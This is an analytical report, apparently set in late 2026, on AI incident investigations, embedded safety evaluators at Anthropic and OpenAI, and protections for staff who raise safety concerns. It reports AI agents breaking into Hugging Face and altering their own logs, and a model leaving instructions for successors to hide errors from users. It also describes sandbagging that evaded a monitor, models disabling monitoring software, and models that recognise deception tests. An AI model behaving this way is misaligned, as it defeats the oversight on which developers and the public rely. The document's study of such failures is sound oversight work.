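Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But even if every developer has this problem, OpenAI may still have handled it badly. METR has also taken on an inquiry into Anthropic's incidents. If it can ask the same questions there, it could help show which failures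 the two companies share and which come from how one of them runs its tests.

### What a standing investigator would need

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report asked OpenAI to allow "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States and has the legal power to inspect wreckage and records and to subpoena witnesses. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help because they know the aircraft best, but the board directs the work and decides what to publish. By that standard, METR's reliance on OpenAI's researchers was normal, but OpenAI's control over the scope and the redactions was not.

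METR says an investigator of AI incidents would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, permission to run the models involved, and the ability to search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a deeper inquiry, the developer would retrain a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. At OpenAI, METR had interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but it could not run the main model or investigate its training.

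The NTSB's job is easier in some ways than an AI investigator's would be. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas Hugging Face had to discover this break-in for itself, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only about a week after the attack ended. A standing AI investigator would therefore depend on mandatory incident reporting to learn that there was anything to investigate. An aircraft also doesn't alter its own flight recorder's data, but some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of what they had done, so developers would need to keep logs on a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

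AI investigators could have an advantage over air crash investigators, who cannot fly a wrecked aircraft again. A developer can run a saved model many times in a secure copy of the original environment, changing one condition at a time. These runs could show, for instance, whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if all their tasks had been possible.

Air accident investigators also aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that people will speak freely. The Hugging Face case doesn't separate learning from blame in this way. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents became evidence against it within weeks, and other developers may conclude that they should count their own incidents less carefully. Protecting what staff tell a safety investigator would reduce that risk. The protection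 shouldn't extend to the underlying records, or a company could keep them from prosecutors by giving them to the investigator first.

The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, which would be too slow here. METR suggests narrower initial investigations to establish the basic facts quickly, and its team published within about six weeks of the attack. A permanent body could do the same and then spend longer on the causes. It could start sooner if evaluators were already working inside the company, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September.

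## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and can see its internal systems, but answers to an outside organisation. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to ask for each batch of transcripts, and they left after six days. An embedded team would already have had passes, laptops and some idea of where the records were. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such teams. By the end of November they had announced a combined seven partnerships, on very different terms.

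### The September pledges

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that they were the first step of his plan. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman replied the same day that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

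Employee-like access is a high standard. An OpenAI researcher who studies misbehaving models can read colleagues' messages, look up old experiments and ask coworkers why a training run went wrong. An evaluator with the same access could do all of this, and could then publish a conclusion the company disliked.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". One of its four commitments is to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). A company could meet a commitment like that by hiring a firm of its choice for a week. METR has already piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta, and such work might well count.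 Koch et al. object that the Accord leaves companies to police themselves, and point out that two days after signing it, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had been a contact for outside evaluators.

### Why bank examiners are an imperfect model

Anthropic wants evaluators inside the company because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of that information would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it will instead give outsiders deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions. It compares them to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners in its offices to spot dangerous risk-taking early.

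Anthropic admits that the comparison with bank examiners isn't perfect. A regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them. They can demand records, and the regulator can fine the bank or order it to change. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to do anything. Even with the regulator's powers behind them, examiners sometimes fail. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't get the bank to fix them before it collapsed in 2023.

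METR also has only six people at Anthropic, whereas a large bank gets whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the paperwork, though he would still prefer having the team to having none.

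How much six people can find depends on how common the problem is. Anthropic's monitoring sends about 100,000 transcripts a week to further automated review. Suppose the six did nothing but read a random sample of these, ten each per working day, or 300 a week. If 1% of the transcripts showed some kind of misbehaviour, the chance of seeing at least one example in the first week would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

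If only one transcript in 10,000 showed a problem, a small team would have about a 3% chance of finding it in a week, 16% in six weeks and 79% in a year. The team can therefore find common problems quickly, but to find rare ones it needs either a long stay or a good idea of where to look. Talking to staff is the obvious way to get such ideas.

METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner, whose reports are normally confidential by law. Those reports can still have an effect because the regulator can act on them. An evaluator without legal powers can only tell people what it found, so company control over publication limits it much more.

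### The negotiations over what evaluators may publish

Both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, less than a month after the pledges, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters report (carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). One of them said Anthropic's position in some of its talks seemed to have changed by 8 October.

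The companies were worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, but this would make it very hard for an employee to speak frankly. They also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have serious drawbacks, because few organisations have the skills and comparing developers is one of the most useful things they can do.

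Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. But Reuters also saw an existing contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. If almost everything inside the company counts as confidential, this in effect gives the developer approval over the text.

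Evaluators have to keep secrets safe. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, one of two notable security incidents that year. The key gave no access to unreleased models, but an evaluator that works inside several developers will be an attractive target.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It is developing three levels of access for evaluators, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

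1. Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
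3. Evaluators get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those at level two. METR is at this level.

METR's six staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the level of risk, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. METR also keeps the team's work from its other staff, including researchers on other Anthropic projects.

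Evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or model architecture. The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Excluding architecture, the design of the network itself, is harder to defend because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken monitoring of its chain of thought. Anthropic is worried about leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, and it says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. But Anthropic decides when they do, and evaluators won't know to ask about a design change if they don't know it has happened.

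The embedded team's redaction categories will also need watching. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report on acceleration, which came from a separate project that began in August. If the categories cover the same kind of evidence, METR will again be able to publish its conclusions but not the evidence others need to check them.

The tiers make some sense, since a company has good reason to be careful with an organisation it has never worked with. But an evaluator at level one needs permission to publish, which falls short of Amodei's promise that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. Anthropic also decides who moves up. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to deliver a review that Anthropic likes. Anthropic could weaken that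 incentive by publishing the conditions for promotion beforehand, or by letting someone else decide whether an evaluator has met them.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work will include testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

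Together the two companies would spend at least $400 million a year. That would pay for 800 evaluators at $500,000 each, although some of the money will presumably go on software and computing. This spending could solve the problem of size that Krell describes.

Anthropic's evaluator, Accenture, has strong commercial ties to the company. Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A report that made Claude look unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluations, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

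By Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the loss would certainly affect the people who run its Claude practice. METR comes closer to meeting these criteria because it takes no fee, but it relies on free tokens from the companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

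### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, each with a separate task. Depending on what each evaluation needs, assessors get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connects the programme to the White House Accord.

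Apollo Research is to send six people to OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A developer that uses each model to help build the next has reason to want this checked.

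METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). This six-week pilot was due to start in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they have yet to settle.

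Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will use its software to monitor and debug training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire can afford to be independent, but helping a customer improve its models is a different job from telling the public whether those models are safe.

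The table compares the seven partnerships.

| Partnership | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Payment | Approval of personnel | Publication | Redaction | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Began October 2026 | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Staff encouraged to treat METR as colleagues | No fee | Unclear | No company veto on findings | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR can object publicly |
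| Anthropic and SecureBio | One review | Narrow, for one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | Part of approval | Unclear |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Five-year investment plan | Limited at first | Unclear | Anthropic pays | Unclear | Limited at first | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and training records | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Compute supplied; fee unclear | Unclear | Two reports | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
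| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | Model internals and training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly internal, with some public findings | Confidential material | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, the second preliminary | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large run | Unclear | No fee | Unclear | Public findings | Confidential material | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
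| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests and past transcripts | Researchers approved by OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers compute and equipment | OpenAI approves each person | Transluce has editorial control, but only for results on released models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI's executives, then the Safety and Security Committee |

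Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's power to set different terms for each assessor. Some variation makes sense, because an assessor checking training rewards needs different records from one checking a monitoring system. There seems to be less reason for the right to publish to depend on what is being assessed.

### A damaging finding about an internal-only model

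*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail, enough to work out what would happen to a particular piece of bad news. Suppose that in January Transluce's staff find that a model OpenAI uses only internally recognises the company's deception tests, and that it behaves well on them but lies to researchers in ordinary work.

OpenAI would find out first, since the agreement gives it the report before publication. If Transluce's contact there tried to play down the result, Transluce could go to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings in any case. This is a real strength of the agreement, because it means a middle manager couldn't suppress the result.

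The public report would not include a fault found in one of OpenAI's internal-only models, because Transluce has agreed not to publish results about such models, even with the sensitive details removed. OpenAI's customers wouldn't learn of the fault from the report, and neither would other developers whose models might share it. A government institute would learn of it only if OpenAI or the committee chose to disclose it.

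Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers will learn nothing from this statement if Transluce includes it in every report. If Transluce includes it only after finding something bad, readers will soon work out what it means, and OpenAI may object that Transluce has indirectly disclosed the finding.

There are some ways round the restriction. Transluce could run the same deception tests on a released model and, if the tests failed there too, publish that result. OpenAI might later release the internal model, but companies often change a model before release, so Transluce and OpenAI might disagree about whether the original result still applied. A state attorney general could also subpoena the full report, and would know to ask for it because Transluce has announced that an unredacted version will exist.

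It would then be up to the committee to act. Its power to halt a release is of little use if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model, and outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop internal use.

OpenAI has a commercial reason for the rule, because results about an unreleased model could reveal the model's abilities to rivals. But a company that automates its research uses its internal models to do it, so the restriction covers the models that matter most for self-improvement. Anthropic let METR publish at least some facts about unreleased models in its acceleration report, such as roughly when the company finished training them.

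### Apollo's four claims

Evaluators often look for anything that might be wrong. Apollo and OpenAI have instead agreed on four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training gave the models no reason to engage in subversion.
2. Models don't resort to it even when skilled testers try hard to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's staff were using it for their own work.
4. If a model were planning subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

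This makes it harder for either side to change the question after seeing the answer. It also shows what access Apollo needs. To test the claim about training, for example, Apollo can search the training records for cases where a model was highly rewarded for deceiving someone. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI gives it a starting point. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions a finding that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for.

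The claim about internal use is a universal one, so a single example would refute it, but no number of clean transcripts would prove it. It also depends on the claim about detection. OpenAI's monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases in which GPT-6 Astra sandbagged on instruction. If a model made ten real attempts at subversion and a monitor had an 11% chance of catching each, independently of the rest, the chance that it caught none would be

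0.89¹⁰ ≈ 31%.

Real subversion may be easier or harder to detect than sandbagging that a model was instructed to do. Still, Apollo should establish how well the monitoring works before it is reassured by finding no subversion.

An agreed list of claims can leave out things that nobody thought of or that the company preferred not to include. Apollo's access covers the agreed claims, for particular models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, although it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to publish the limits of its work, including the questions it couldn't assess.

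Apollo's position is a little awkward in other ways. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's anti-scheming training, so it may now be judging the results of methods its colleagues helped to refine. It also offers its own monitoring product, Watcher. Apollo should disclose both facts in its reports, though neither is a reason to distrust its findings in advance.

### What evaluators asked for

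METR published proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. It also said evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

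Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what METR asked for, except that it excludes architecture. It is less clear whether METR can interview staff without Anthropic knowing who said what. Anthropic's agreements with SecureBio and Accenture fall well short of what METR asked for, though Anthropic presents them as early stages.

OpenAI does fairly well at disclosing the limits of these evaluations. Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This improves on METR's spring pilot with four companies, in which METR did not flag every redaction. OpenAI does much worse at giving access. It admits in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

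Critics concluded that OpenAI had gone back on Altman's September promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he had also been the technical contact for outside evaluators after the Hugging Face break-in, so he knew what such work required. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, and thinks the scheme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord. But he agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

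In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements may be true, but the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, because Altman had named the standard himself and Anthropic had come close to meeting it a month earlier.

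The sharpest dispute is over contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

Apollo's rules show how OpenAI controls these conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and mistakes, since one engineer may not know the whole story. But asking OpenAI for confirmation reveals that someone told Apollo about the monitor, and if only three people knew,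 the company may soon identify the engineer.

Apollo can ask to speak to people who aren't on OpenAI's approved list. If one of them approaches Apollo first, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This means an engineer who thinks the evaluators are looking in the wrong place can't explain why until OpenAI knows about the contact.

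## Employees who speak to outsiders

Six weeks before OpenAI announced its terms for embedded evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI told them they were dismissed for their contact with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

### The October dismissals

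The dispute began after the news site The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected a leak and began looking for the source. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to write to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

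OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and each heard a different reason. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation that Greenblatt had worked on. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

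Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work and had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. She had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. But OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI alleges a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described publicly and denies firing them for raising concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, OpenAI adds that they broke its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling. All three deny giving confidential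 information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that he and Greenblatt also talked on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved. They disagree about what the three researchers did wrong and why OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former staff, but three different explanations, none in writing, do little to support a claim that the rules were clear. The company may have lost trust in the researchers because it found disappearing messages to a suspect and couldn't recover their contents. That would explain the dismissals even if there was no leak and no plot against safety staff. Balesni half hoped the explanation was innocent and that tired and paranoid people had run the investigation badly, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI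 fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

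### What staff can tell an outsider

The House letter also says that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers, who drew on a report in The New York Times, complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. An evaluator who had heard the same warning in the spring could have asked to see the monitoring before anything went wrong.

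Fear can sharply reduce the chance that an evaluator hears such a warning. Suppose five employees know about a problem and each has an independent 30% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If dismissals elsewhere in the company cut each person's chance to 5%, that falls to about 23%. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily avoid doing the same.

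Evaluators can complain publicly if a company gives them too little access, but they may not know exactly what to ask for. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither named a request OpenAI had refused. An employee who knew the training records could tell Apollo which ones would settle the question.

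The October dispute centres on information that is both a trade secret and a safety concern. A design that lets a model reason without writing down its steps might be valuable to rivals, but evaluators also need to know about it. Balesni had drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. He says he removed OpenAI's secrets from it and got permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. That can work for a general proposal, but not for a warning that a particular model has such a design, because the warning itself reveals the secret.

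### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI had previously used equity to keep former employees quiet. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo could be sure of keeping nearly $2 million of vested equity only if he signed a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

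In May 2024 OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. It also said it had never taken anyone's vested equity and never would, as Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports. That may well be true, but the threat of losing equity can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

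OpenAI had also dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks that April, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for. He could therefore dispute the charge in public, which is much harder for the three employees fired in 2026.

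### "A Right to Warn" and its four demands

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies to make four promises. Companies and legislators have since acted on these requests unevenly.

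1. **Allow criticism about risks, and never punish it by taking vested equity.** OpenAI had largely conceded this two weeks earlier. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.
2. **Provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.** OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and California now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Neither gives staff a route to independent experts.
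3. **Support open criticism, including to the public and outside experts, if staff protect trade secrets.** Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's embedded team. OpenAI says it welcomes criticism, and before his dismissal Korbak posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. The October dismissals make it hard to know how far that permission extends.
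4. **Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail.** No frontier developer appears to have promised this. It is the hardest demand to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

### How a protected disclosure works

The law forbids employers to punish employees for making protected disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives this protection to some staff of frontier developers. Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that, in one test out of 20, an internal model switches off the software that monitors it. Her managers know but keep using the model to meet a deadline, which breaks no law.

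1. **The subject.** California's general whistleblower law doesn't help her, because it protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also covers a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That roughly means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model escaped its developer's control. She has a good case if the model also has strong hacking skills and internet access. A general fear that AI is moving too fast would not be enough.
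2. **Her job.** SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She qualifies, but a product engineer who saw the same test might not, and neither would a contractor.
3. **The recipient.** She can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role with authority to investigate. She can also use the company's anonymous channel, in which case the company must update her monthly and tell its officers and directors about such reports at least quarterly. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to METR or a journalist.
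4. **The proof.** She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she can be honestly mistaken. Dated notes and test results would help, but taking confidential files home could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.
5. **The aftermath.** If the company dismisses her, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

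Placing this burden on the company matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and other employees will notice this.

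Even a fully protected report doesn't oblige the company to stop using the model. The attorney general could investigate, but might find that the company broke no law. SB 53 also would not have protected the conversations with METR and Redwood that Korbak and Balesni describe, because neither organisation is a public authority.

### The federal bill and the European rules

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help the researcher more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. She could report her managers' inaction without first linking it to 50 casualties.

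Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passed that bill without equivalent protections for staff, employees in California could have less protection than they do now.

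The European Union's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. It also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have not acted within three to six months, or when the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

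The directive covers breaches of EU law, so it does not automatically cover dangers that are lawful. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a developer that ignored a model disabling its monitors might breach that duty. The researcher in San Francisco would still struggle to use European employment protections against an American employer, especially over a model the company had never offered in Europe.

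### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees can also criticise their companies together. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 staff of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing" according to the three researchers' October letter, later counted 1,386 signatories. She guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier laboratory employees.

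Industry leaders soon adopted a term from the letter, as in the title of Amodei's September essay. But by then Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and METR's report on the break-in had alarmed many people, so the leaders' change in language can't be attributed to the letter alone. The executives then made promises about outside evaluators, and Congress passed no law to slow the companies down.

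The 2023 staff letter at OpenAI had a much faster effect, partly because its signatories threatened to leave. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff criticism works because companies fear losing the people they need. On that view, "Pacing the Frontier" might have achieved more if its signatories had said what they would do if their employers ignored them.

Signing a joint letter with 1,386 signatories is safer than complaining alone, because many of the signatories work for rival companies and a company can hardly dismiss all of its own employees who signed. But a joint letter can only contain what all its signatories are allowed to know and say publicly. Employees can use one to call for slower development, but not to disclose that a model switched off its monitor on a particular day.

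### The case for keeping secrets

Companies also have good reasons to distrust unofficial conversations. In October federal agents arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff had long complained that security was too weak and that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects, so some of the people raising concerns inside the company wanted more secrecy.

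Well-meaning employees can also misjudge what is safe to share. If 1,000 people know a secret and each has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to reveal it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and a sound reason not to let every employee choose their own confidant. Korbak reasonably calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but they also destroy evidence that could clear someone of a leak.

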